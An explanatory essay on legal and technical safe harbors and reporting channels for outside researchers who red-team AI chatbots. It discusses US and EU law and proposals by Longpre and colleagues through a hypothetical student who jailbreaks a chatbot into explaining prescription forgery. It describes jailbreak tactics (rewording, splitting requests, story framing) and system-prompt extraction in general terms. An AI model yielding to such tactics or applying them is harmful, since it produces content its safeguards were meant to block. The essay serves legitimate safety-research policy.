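# Safe harbors and vulnerability reporting for outside testing of AI models

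## What are a research safe harbor and a vulnerability reporting channel?

People outside AI companies test the companies' models for faults, often by doing things the companies' rules forbid. A research safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects these people from penalties for the testing if they follow stated conditions. A vulnerability reporting channel is a way for them to report the faults they find to someone who can fix them. It can be an email address, a web form, a programme that pays for findings, or a coordinating body that passes reports on. Both come from software security, where they took decades to develop.

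Suppose a graduate student wants to know how well a public chatbot follows its rules. She opens an ordinary account and asks how to forge a prescription. The chatbot refuses. Over an afternoon she rewords the request, splits it into parts and puts it in a story, and eventually gets a full answer. The same story also works on a rival company's chatbot.

Her method is a jailbreak, an input or technique that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. Her afternoon's work is red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to attack its systems as an enemy would. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test released models with or without the company's consent.

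The student's first problem is that she doesn't have consent. Each developer publishes a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that usually goes well beyond what the law forbids. When she signed up, she accepted the terms of service, a contract that she breaches if she violates that policy. The developer can then sue her or, far more simply, suspend, close or slow down her account, which is called account enforcement. It has a decent reason for these powers, since a real forger might type exactly what she typed.

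Her second problem is whether to report the result to the developer, tell the rival as well, post the trick online or keep quiet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 reporting systems and presents a single form that can send one report to many recipients. It found that developers often list two or three addresses for different kinds of report, that even experienced AI researchers struggle to choose between them, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. Companies that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so she would also have to tell the rival herself.

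A safe harbor and a reporting channel solve different problems, and having one does not provide the other. A company can promise not to sue a researcher but have nobody reading the reports she sends. It can also thank her for a report and still close her account over the testing behind it.

She has found a flaw, the broadest term, which covers any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy. Two of the questions at the start of the FLARE-AI form narrow it down. One is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Someone could, so it is also a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. The other is whether it has already caused harm. It hasn't yet, but if a forger uses it to fill a prescription, that will be an incident. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English also has a flaw, even if no attacker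 is involved, but many channels built for security reports have no obvious place for it.

A company that wants such reports usually publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test, how to report and what the company will do in return. A bug bounty also pays for valid findings within a stated scope. *Protecting Security Researchers* (Evans, 2018), written for the file-storage company Dropbox, treats the policy as the foundation and the bounty as optional. A company normally puts its safe harbor, if it has one, in the disclosure policy, so people tend to treat the two as one.

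### What counts as good faith

Every safe harbor needs some way to exclude people acting in bad faith. Most do this by requiring good faith, and the most widely copied wording comes from the US government. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, where the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy, section *9-48.000* of the Department's manual, gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. The Department took its three-part definition from the Register of Copyrights, who had recommended it in October 2021 for exemptions from a different law.

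- **Purpose.** The person accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
- **Manner.** The person does so "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- **Use of results.** What the person learns serves "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

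The purpose part is partly circular, because it explains good faith using the phrase "good-faith testing", so the other two parts supply most of the definition's content. "Designed to avoid" refers to how the tester planned the work, so an accident should not by itself turn research into an attack. "Primarily" allows the tester to use the results for other ends too, such as writing a thesis chapter or collecting a bounty. The manual's example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner, and the Department of Justice warned when it announced the policy that claiming to do research is not a "free pass".

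The student's manner and her use of the results look fine so far, but it is unclear whether she found a "security flaw or vulnerability". She didn't break into anything or see anyone else's data. She had a conversation with a product, and it gave a response its maker did not want. A security professional might or might not call that a vulnerability.

Longpre and colleagues removed the doubt in 2024 by broadening the definition to cover attempts to draw out any unwanted behavior that the company's usage policy normally prohibits. They call this wider activity safety research. It includes trying to get a model to produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive imagery, as well as the forged prescription.

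Each company's list of prohibitions sets the boundary of protected research roughly where testers need protection, even though the company can rewrite the list whenever it likes. A tester whose work the usage policy allows needs little protection from it. The manner test is harder to apply here than in ordinary security work, where the harms to avoid are fairly concrete, such as leaked records or a crashed service. The student's transcript harms nobody while it sits on her laptop, so whether she acted carefully depends a good deal on what she does with it next.

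### How software security arrived at both

Both mechanisms grew out of disputes between companies and the people who found security flaws in their products. disclose.io, a project that promotes standard safe harbor terms, keeps an archive, *Research Threats*, of 75 confirmed cases going back to 2000. In 2001 the recording industry used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks, to threaten the computer scientist Ed Felten over his work on defeating four watermarking schemes for music. He published it anyway later that year. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a gag order against three researchers who had found weaknesses in its fare cards. The authority hired them as consultants after the order was lifted.

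Campaigners maintain the archive and count legal letters that led to no further legal action alongside lawsuits, so the total of 75 is a poor measure of how often research ends in court. Some entries are also debatable. In May 2026, Microsoft mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit in a statement about a researcher who had published unpatched Windows vulnerabilities. Many in the field read this as a threat, and Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue anyone solely for legitimate research. A 2015 US government survey of 414 security researchers, cited by Elazari (2018), gives a better idea of the effect on researchers. In it, 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability.

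Researchers could also make a threat, which was to publish the flaws they found. In 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote a model policy that eventually gave vendors five working days to respond. The same year CERT/CC (2000), a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would make every report public after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has that default. Google's in-house bug-hunting team, Google Project Zero (2019), gives vendors 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing. These policies are forms of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and the details come out at an agreed time. According to disclose.io's *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), most of the industry has settled on about 90 days.

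Companies began paying for bug reports earlier, but the practice spread slowly. In 1983, the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, but few companies copied the offer, according to Duo's *Lawyers Bugs and Money When Bug Bounties Went Boom*. In 1995, Netscape began paying cash for security bugs in its browser. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* reports that the usual prize was $500 until 2010, when Google raised its top reward to $1,337 and other companies started to outbid it.

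The promise not to sue came last. *Earliest provenance root of the dioterms lineage*, disclose.io's history of its own wording, traces the clause to a free template that the bug bounty company Bugcrowd released in July 2014. The template promised no legal action but didn't name any statute. Elazari reports that only 17 of 77 disclosure policies on the bounty platform HackerOne in January 2016 promised not to take legal action. The other 60 invited outsiders to attack a system and report what they found, but left the company free to sue them.

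In March 2018, Dropbox changed its policy to describe research within the rules as "authorized" conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That word matters because the law punishes access without authorization. Dropbox also let anyone copy the text, and that August disclose.io merged it with templates from Bugcrowd and Elazari. In 2020, the US government ordered every federal civilian agency to publish a disclosure policy.

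HackerOne now offers its customers two standard safe harbor texts. One covers research on websites, software and other traditional systems, and new programmes get it by default. The other covers AI research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and a company has to switch it on. Adopting either text doesn't change the list of targets that a programme accepts.

### What is different about AI

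Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbors for researchers who test AI models in good faith. A legal safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue these researchers and to treat their testing as authorized. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts, or to restore them on appeal. A vendor of desktop software can threaten to sue, but it cannot easily stop a researcher from testing a copy at home, which researchers can often buy. The best-known AI models run on the developer's machines and, as Longpre and colleagues point out, require an account, unlike search engines. The developer can therefore end a project in seconds by suspending the account, without going to court. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama family, are a partial exception, since testers can run them on their own computers without an account.

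The evidence is also harder to handle. In security research, a tester who comes across other people's data is expected to stop, report it and delete her copies, because one exposed record is enough to prove the flaw. The student could not stop early, because she had not shown that the safeguards failed until the chatbot wrote out the forbidden answer. Her proof is therefore the same material the safeguards were meant to prevent. This is uncomfortable when the material is a forged prescription, but when an image generator produces sexual images of children, it can be a crime even to possess the evidence or attach it to a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. Their own form has a question about such material at the start, and reporters who have it are directed to the proper authorities instead of submitting the report through the form.

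Disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that a fix will exist at some point. A conventional bug tends to sit in particular lines of code, which the vendor can correct in an update. A jailbreak exploits behavior the model learned in training. Even if the developer blocks the student's exact wording, adds a filter or retrains the model, the same request may still get through inside a different story, so it is unclear when Project Zero's 30 days would begin. The student often cannot tell from outside which layer failed, because an input filter, the model itself and the user interface can each stop an answer. The rival's chatbot has the same weakness, and its developer will follow its own timetable, so a public write-up that is safe for one company's users may help attackers harm the other's.

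The table sets the two mechanisms side by side as they apply to her.

| | Research safe harbor | Vulnerability reporting channel |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | Whether she can test without a lawsuit or a lost account | Where her finding goes, who reads it and when she may publish |
| When it applies | While she tests, and later if the company considers action against her | From the moment she has something to report |
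| Whom it binds | The company that made the promise, as long as she keeps to the conditions | The company, to whatever response it has promised; her, to any terms on confidentiality and timing that she accepts |
| What it leaves open | Whether anyone fixes the flaw; what prosecutors or other companies may do | Whether she had permission to test; whether she keeps her account; whether a lasting fix exists |

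## What risks does an outside tester run, and which has the law removed?

The student who got a chatbot to explain how to forge a prescription could lose her account, be sued for breach of contract or under either of two federal statutes, or, in theory, go to prison. The more severe penalties are less likely. The US government has done the most to reduce the risk of prosecution, which was already the least likely, and has left account closures to the companies.

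### Losing the account

A company's terms normally let it close an account at will, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024, they found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their usage policies.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. The group withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts were suspended or what the researchers had typed beforehand.

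They describe only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, who was testing whether Midjourney's generator would copy existing works. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a review of requests for exemptions from copyright law, Midjourney banned Southen twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts, finished the project and lost those accounts as well, along with his subscription fees.

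Longpre and colleagues add that repeated suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to return. The Copyright Office was not persuaded, noting that they hadn't compared the cost with a typical research budget and that Southen had completed his work anyway. The objection is fair in Southen's case, but many labs use the same accounts for other research, so one suspension can halt projects unrelated to jailbreaks.

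Enforcement also varies widely between companies. *Masterkey*, a study the Copyright Office looked at, tested jailbreak prompts on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble. It left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of the main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Longpre and colleagues found OpenAI's enforcement "often lax" in 2024, though many researchers were still nervous about testing its models.

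### Breach of contract

To win damages for breach of contract, a company has to show that a valid contract existed, that the user broke it and that the company lost something as a result. The student's jailbreaking meets the second requirement.

The loss is much harder to show. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) puts the recoverable damages for breaking a website's terms at or near zero if the researcher did no serious damage to the site. The student used a trivial amount of computing. The company would have a better argument that it suffered a loss if somebody ran a million automated prompts through free accounts, because answering prompts costs money.

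Xiao and colleagues treat a breach of terms as a risk to manage. Lawyers cannot advise a client to commit a crime, but they can advise an "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract when the benefits outweigh the consequences. The terms might be unenforceable, or the company might not want to enforce them. Many US states also have laws that let a defendant get a suit that targets public advocacy dismissed quickly and recover her legal fees.

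All of this is more reassuring to people who already have a lawyer, because a company can easily send a threatening letter that can be expensive for a student to answer. Some companies put the threat in their terms of service. Midjourney's 2023 terms warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

### Suits under the anti-hacking law

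The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds the access she has. In most of these suits, the company must also show at least $5,000 in losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing damage, within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second kind of claim in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though not for that purpose. The test is whether the person got into a part of the computer that was off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

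On this reading the student looks fairly safe. A usage policy mostly restricts purposes, and she was allowed to use the chatbot that gave her the text. It is riskier for a tester to get an AI agent to show her another customer's files or run commands on the developer's servers. She has then reached something that was closed to her, and it may not matter much that she did it by asking. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) described the law on attacks like these as complex and confusing. The Court's later decision in *Van Buren* settled part of that confusion, but the case was about a man typing searches into a database, and it's a stretch to say that it settles how the law applies when a model retrieves the data.

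Companies can also accuse a tester of hacking without suing over it. In February 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper had tested OpenAI's model. It made the accusation while asking a court to dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright suit.

### Suits under section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics that included Longpre supported him and asked the Office to extend the exemption to research into other harmful outputs.

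The Copyright Office refused the exemption. According to the final rule as published by Justia (2024), the petitioners had to prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, gave two reasons why they had not. First, the companies' control over their own platforms stopped the researchers, and an exemption would not change that control. Second, most of the researchers' methods, which the Office examined in some detail, probably did not involve circumvention.

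| What a tester does | Is it circumvention? | The Office's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a login system | It could be | A password check is a textbook access control |
| Opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's | No | She supplies valid credentials, and most district courts say that using these is not circumvention |
| Slows her automated prompts to stay under a rate limit | No | This is closer to compliance, and OpenAI publishes instructions for it |
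| Switches internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not, on thin evidence | One court found that a block on some routes does not control access if other routes stay open |
| Writes jailbreak prompts | Probably not | Safeguards don't require a key, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |
| Fine-tunes a model until its safety training weakens | Probably not | Harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect by accident |

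The reasoning about jailbreaks depends on how easily the safeguards fail. Safeguards that a nearly endless variety of prompts can bypass do little to control access, and the Register noted that one study had found OpenAI's filters missing 60% of phishing-related content without any attack. A developer with much tighter filters might have a better argument that jailbreaking them is circumvention. The Register said that adding a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt was the method most like traditional circumvention, though she doubted that even this would qualify.

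The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with her on one point. In its letter, NTIA (2024) argued that a tester does circumvent a measure by using a jailbreak to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, if the developer has trained the model not to reveal them. NTIA supported the exemption and complained that companies were using access controls to resist research that could uncover flaws in their products.

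Testers lost their petition for an exemption from section 1201, but the refusal is still useful to them because it officially explains, at length, why the section probably doesn't apply to them. The Register worried that granting an exemption could imply that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

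Courts don't have to follow the Office, however. The Register also wrote in a footnote about evading bans, "This is not an approval of this conduct." If she had reached the question, she would have had "significant reservations" about letting people bypass controls on servers they had no legal right to use, because heavy use of a generative model costs its owner money and could make free services harder to offer.

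There is already an exemption to section 1201 for security research, and NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read it as covering research on biased or discriminatory outputs too. She declined. The broader reading wouldn't have helped much, because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and a tester of a hosted chatbot usually has neither. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and the Register invited researchers to come back with evidence that section 1201 is stopping them.

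### Criminal charges

Criminal liability under the anti-hacking law depends on the same question of access. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has barred its prosecutors from charging people merely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. The Department's examples include embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on rental sites. To charge someone with exceeding her access, prosecutors generally need a boundary set in code or configuration and evidence that she knew she was crossing it.

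Most jailbreaking falls outside that, whether the person is a researcher or a teenager doing it for fun.

The policy's better-known exception for good-faith research protects AI testers less because it is limited to "security" research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Before writing its safe harbor text for AI research, HackerOne asked the Department for guidance on AI and received none. The Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. The letter suggests sympathy for such research, but it concerned copyright and doesn't bind prosecutors.

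A safety tester therefore depends mainly on the rule about terms of service, and she can lose its protection. If a company expressly withdraws her permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that she receives and understands, the Department will treat any later access as unauthorized. It's uncertain whether an automated ban notice is clear enough. But a tester who opens a new account after getting a lawyer's letter is in a much worse position than one who has only broken the terms, even if the Copyright Office would say she circumvented nothing.

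The policy requires prosecutors to consult the computer crime section before they charge anyone under the Act, and to inform the Deputy Attorney General if they go against its recommendation, according to the Department of Justice's announcement. It does not prevent private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* pointed out, and it does not bind state prosecutors. Some state anti-hacking laws are broader than the federal one, according to *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 2021 the Governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against the person who had found and disclosed a leak of private data on a state website.

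The policy covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a tester who lies may need to consider other statutes. Xiao and colleagues faced this problem when planning a study of online age checks, in which participants would wear simple disguises and hold up various ID cards. They had dealt with the access questions, but the study still involved giving a company false information. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it worked. Almost anything done online meets the interstate communications requirement.

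Ordinary jailbreaking doesn't fit the rest of the definition of fraud very well. The student told a chatbot a made-up story, but she wasn't trying to take anything from the company, and it isn't clear that a person can defraud a machine. The fraud theory does have some basis, though. Prosecutors used it against Aaron Swartz, who had disguised his computer's identity while downloading academic articles in bulk. The Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property, which could matter to a tester who tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions. In the tester's favor, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over undercover reporting by ABC because the only scheme was to expose bad practices.

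Two kinds of deception look riskier than lying to a chatbot. One is giving a company's staff a false affiliation to get free credits or special access, because it deceives a person into handing over something of value. The other is making a convincing fake ID to test an identity check, because making the document can itself be a crime. Xiao and colleagues suggest following the practice of film prop makers, who produce documents that are convincing only on camera, avoid real people's names and destroy the props afterwards. They also note that a tenured professor can take risks that a graduate student on a visa can't.

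### Whether the risks put testers off

Longpre et al. collected complaints from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people to try something, then copied whatever had gone unpunished. Some picked milder subjects, testing text when images would have been more revealing. Others showed their findings only to close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes.

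The group admitted that the sample was skewed. It included only people who had chosen to do safety research, not those whom the legal uncertainty had already put off, so it probably missed the people most affected. The group was also campaigning for a safe harbor, and it didn't count how often each complaint came up.

The Copyright Office examined these complaints more closely than anyone else, and they proved to be weak evidence about section 1201. The researchers cited no project dropped because of that law and no company that had threatened to use it. The Office also listed several jailbreak studies on closed platforms that had gone ahead without apparent difficulty. NTIA, however, found the researchers' statements persuasive. The Office's view is more convincing, but it applies only to section 1201. On suspensions, the Office accepted that Baidu's and Midjourney's controls gave "some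 evidence" of harm to research.

In the 2015 government survey, 60% of researchers in ordinary software security cited legal threats. It would be unwise to apply that figure to people who test chatbots today, because the researchers surveyed faced a different mix of risks. Few of them could lose access to the product they were testing, and the survey came before both *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy. The 2024 evidence on chatbot testers consists of a few known suspensions and many worried conversations, which is enough to show that some testers hold back but not how many.

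### New protections in Europe

Portugal has gone further than the United States by putting an exemption into its criminal law. According to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*, a decree of December 2025 added an article on "acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity" as part of the law that implements the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The decree came into force on 3 April 2026 (ECIJA, *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal*, 2026).

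Portugal's exemption for security researchers covers some acts that would otherwise be illegal access or interception, but the conditions are strict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that researchers must not seek economic advantage or violate the protection of personal data. They must also look only for flaws they did not create, and must disclose them properly, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*.

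The UK has promised something similar but may deliver less. Its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no public-interest defense. Computer Weekly reported that on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. In February 2026, opposition MPs were still trying to make the government review the need for such a defense, in a debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

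By May 2026 the government had included the reform in its National Security Bill, and Computer Weekly reported that campaigners wanted a full public-interest defense. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that researchers had hoped for a legal safe harbor but that the proposal was "much narrower".

These two reforms matter a great deal to people who probe networks. They help the student less, because they concern unauthorized access and she had an account. They might help someone who gets into another customer's files while testing an AI agent, if a court agrees that the tester was looking for a security vulnerability.

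The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the tester's problem more directly. Companies can sign it voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that it is adequate for this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing their findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing evaluators' accounts, which none of the other government measures covers.

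The evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

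The promise protects only evaluators whom the company has selected. Each company publishes its own criteria and needs to accept only an "adequate number" of applicants. Those it accepts get free access to its most capable models and, in many cases, to versions with the fewest safeguards. A student who finds a jailbreak without having applied beforehand is not protected. The chapter's chairs also drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties.

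### Child sexual abuse material

Some tests remain legally risky because a company's safe harbor cannot waive criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal even for red teaming, particularly with image and video generators. For example, a tester who proves that an image generator will produce sexual images of children ends up possessing such an image.

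In the United States, knowingly possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime. The statute gives a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. This might protect someone who came across an image by accident while testing for something else, but it is a poor basis for research that sets out to generate such images. The 2022 charging policy doesn't help, because it concerns a different law. The copyright exemption would not have helped either, although the Hacking Policy Council listed synthetic child abuse material among the outputs that researchers needed to study.

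UK law on child sexual abuse material covers realistic computer-made images as well as photographs, and treats generating an image as making it. Developers' own staff, like outside testers, therefore risk committing an offense if they check whether a safeguard works. In November 2025 the UK government put forward an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorize particular AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material under set conditions.

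This is the right kind of remedy, because only the state can lift a criminal ban. It is very restricted, and few people would want it broader, since a safe harbor for anyone claiming good faith would give collectors of illegal material an excuse. A tester without authorization has to stop before prompting the model for such material and infer what she can from how it handles legal material.

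## What does a safe harbor promise, and what does it leave out?

An AI company can promise not to sue a tester or block her access, but it can't exempt her from criminal law. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues drafted short model versions of both promises, and hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to adopt them.

### The promise not to sue

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Because the promise includes threats, it covers lawyers' letters as well as lawsuits. Four more clauses deal with particular legal claims.

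The company waives any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against a tester who gets around the technical measures that protect its service. It probably gives up very little by doing so, given the Copyright Office's 2024 ruling, but the tester no longer has to rely on a court agreeing with the Office.

It also declares that it considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. This is probably the most valuable of the four clauses. It can't bind a prosecutor, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access if the computer's owner had publicly authorized it. That might help a tester most against state charges, which the Justice Department's policy doesn't cover. GitHub, the code-hosting company, goes a little further in its bug bounty by naming California's computer crime law alongside the federal ones and promising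 not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy.

Next, the company waives any terms of use and usage policies that would forbid the research, "but only for the limited purpose" of research under the policy. Without this waiver, a company could invite people to test its model in one document and forbid it in another. With it, the student can ask for a forged prescription to test whether the model will produce one without breaking her contract, though using the prescription at a pharmacy would still break it. The waiver doesn't affect any term that lets the company close accounts at will, so the company could still close hers.

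Finally, if someone else takes legal action against the tester, the company will "take steps to make known" that she acted in good faith, which could mean only writing a letter. Longpre and colleagues use "indemnifying" in their abstract, but under this clause the company doesn't pay for a lawyer or cover any damages. Its statement could help if the complaint is about testing on the company's own system, such as when a customer sues because an AI agent exposed their files. It would be nearly useless against the rival whose chatbot the student also jailbroke, because the first company had no right to authorize that.

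In return, the tester accepts duties drawn mostly from security research. She may test only systems the company has put in scope. She must report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. She must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. The usual security rule about accidentally finding other people's data also applies.

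A careful tester would do most of this anyway, but she could lose the protection over a single slip, because the draft applies only "as long as" she complies. GitHub's promise, by contrast, covers accidental violations. The company offering a safe harbor also writes the disclosure policy, so it can later narrow the protection by adding rules or taking systems out of scope, without changing the safe harbor's wording.

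### The promise to keep accounts open

A promise not to sue researchers does not stop a company from suspending their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), written for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, Abdo, Krishnan and colleagues describe how Facebook did this without suing. Two researchers at New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran a browser plug-in that collected the ads Facebook showed to volunteers. In the fall of 2020 Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter. When they refused to disable the plug-in, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from two of the company's tools for studying ads and posts. The Institute represents both researchers, so this is their side of the story, but nobody disputes that they lost the accounts.

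Under the technical safe harbor, the company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. This is weaker than the legal promise and probably has to be, since automated systems can flag an account before any employee looks at it. Longpre and colleagues also say that rate limiting, which restricts how fast an account can send requests, can impede research.

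The company also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the results may be against its interests, and to run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals. Anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse can appeal through a transparent process, and the company will restore the account if the work turns out to have been good-faith research.

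The commitment not to close accounts to protect the company's own interests is the hardest to enforce. A company rarely has to say why it closed an account, so outsiders can't tell whether it was reacting to a suspicious prompt or an embarrassing article. The commitment has value only if the company must give its reasons when a researcher appeals.

The model's safeguards stay on, so the student will still get refusals, and the company can block her jailbreak on the day she reports it. The safe harbor promises only that she won't lose her account for trying to jailbreak the model. If the company takes her account away by mistake, the draft entitles her to get it back, but not to a refund of her subscription or compensation for the lost weeks.

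### Approving researchers in advance or hearing appeals

A company that makes this promise has to work out which accounts belong to researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, both involving outsiders.

In pre-review, someone other than the company approves researchers before they start. The company gives trusted universities, public bodies and nonprofits API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. Each organization authorizes its own researchers and is responsible for any misuse that the company traces to its keys. Longpre and colleagues would let the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, help choose these organizations. The University of Michigan set a loose precedent when it acted as the trusted intermediary for research on data from Meta's social media users.

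Letting an institution such as a university vet researchers saves the company most of that work, and it puts an institution with a reputation to lose behind every account. The institution has to read applications and monitor how people use its access keys, and everyone there could lose access because of one bad researcher. A cautious university would probably turn down the riskiest projects, some of which may be the most worth doing. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company could also sign up very few partners, or leave out its critics.

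The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a version of pre-review in which the company picks the evaluators. The chapter protects them from retaliation and bars the company from training its models on their prompts or the answers without express permission. The training restriction matters because a model that has trained on a test may pass it without being any safer. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta and Midjourney aren't on the list.

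In post-review, researchers use ordinary accounts and appeal if the company suspends them. The company publishes its criteria and the outcomes, and ideally someone independent hears the appeal. Researchers don't need a university's backing, and they can start testing the same day they have an idea.

A researcher also suffers when the company suspends her account by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days as a fair timeline for appeals, and until she wins hers, she can't use the account for her project or anything else. The company also has to handle appeals from forgers, since any of them can claim to have been doing research. Publishing the criteria for these decisions makes them fairer, but it also lets forgers learn what to claim.

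In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketch a combination of the two. A researcher fills in a form before starting, with her name, API key, institution, collaborators, timeline and the sensitive topics she plans to test. If the company later flags her account, its staff look for the form. If there isn't one, they can suspend her. If there is, they check three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognized academic or research institution
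- whether the violations match the topics and dates on the form
- whether she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a vulnerability without warning the company

If the company is still worried after she passes, it can suspend her, but it must then give its reasons to her institution or supervisor. She can appeal, and the company can ask her department whether it stands by the work. Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors", which sounds plausible because few forgers will have a department head willing to vouch for them.

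But the scheme would also have ruled out Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned and the only one of the paper's 23 authors without a listed affiliation. The Knight Institute's own proposal avoided this problem by protecting projects regardless of who runs them. The institute argued that people without formal credentials do much useful research, and that platforms should not be able to decide who counts as a researcher.

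Registration also gives the company advance notice of a test. If its staff know which account will test which topic, they could treat that account differently, and the researcher would then learn little about what ordinary users get. There's no sign that any company has done this, but an independent test shouldn't have to rely on the company's restraint. People also find many jailbreaks by experimenting casually, as the student did, and few would register before doing that.

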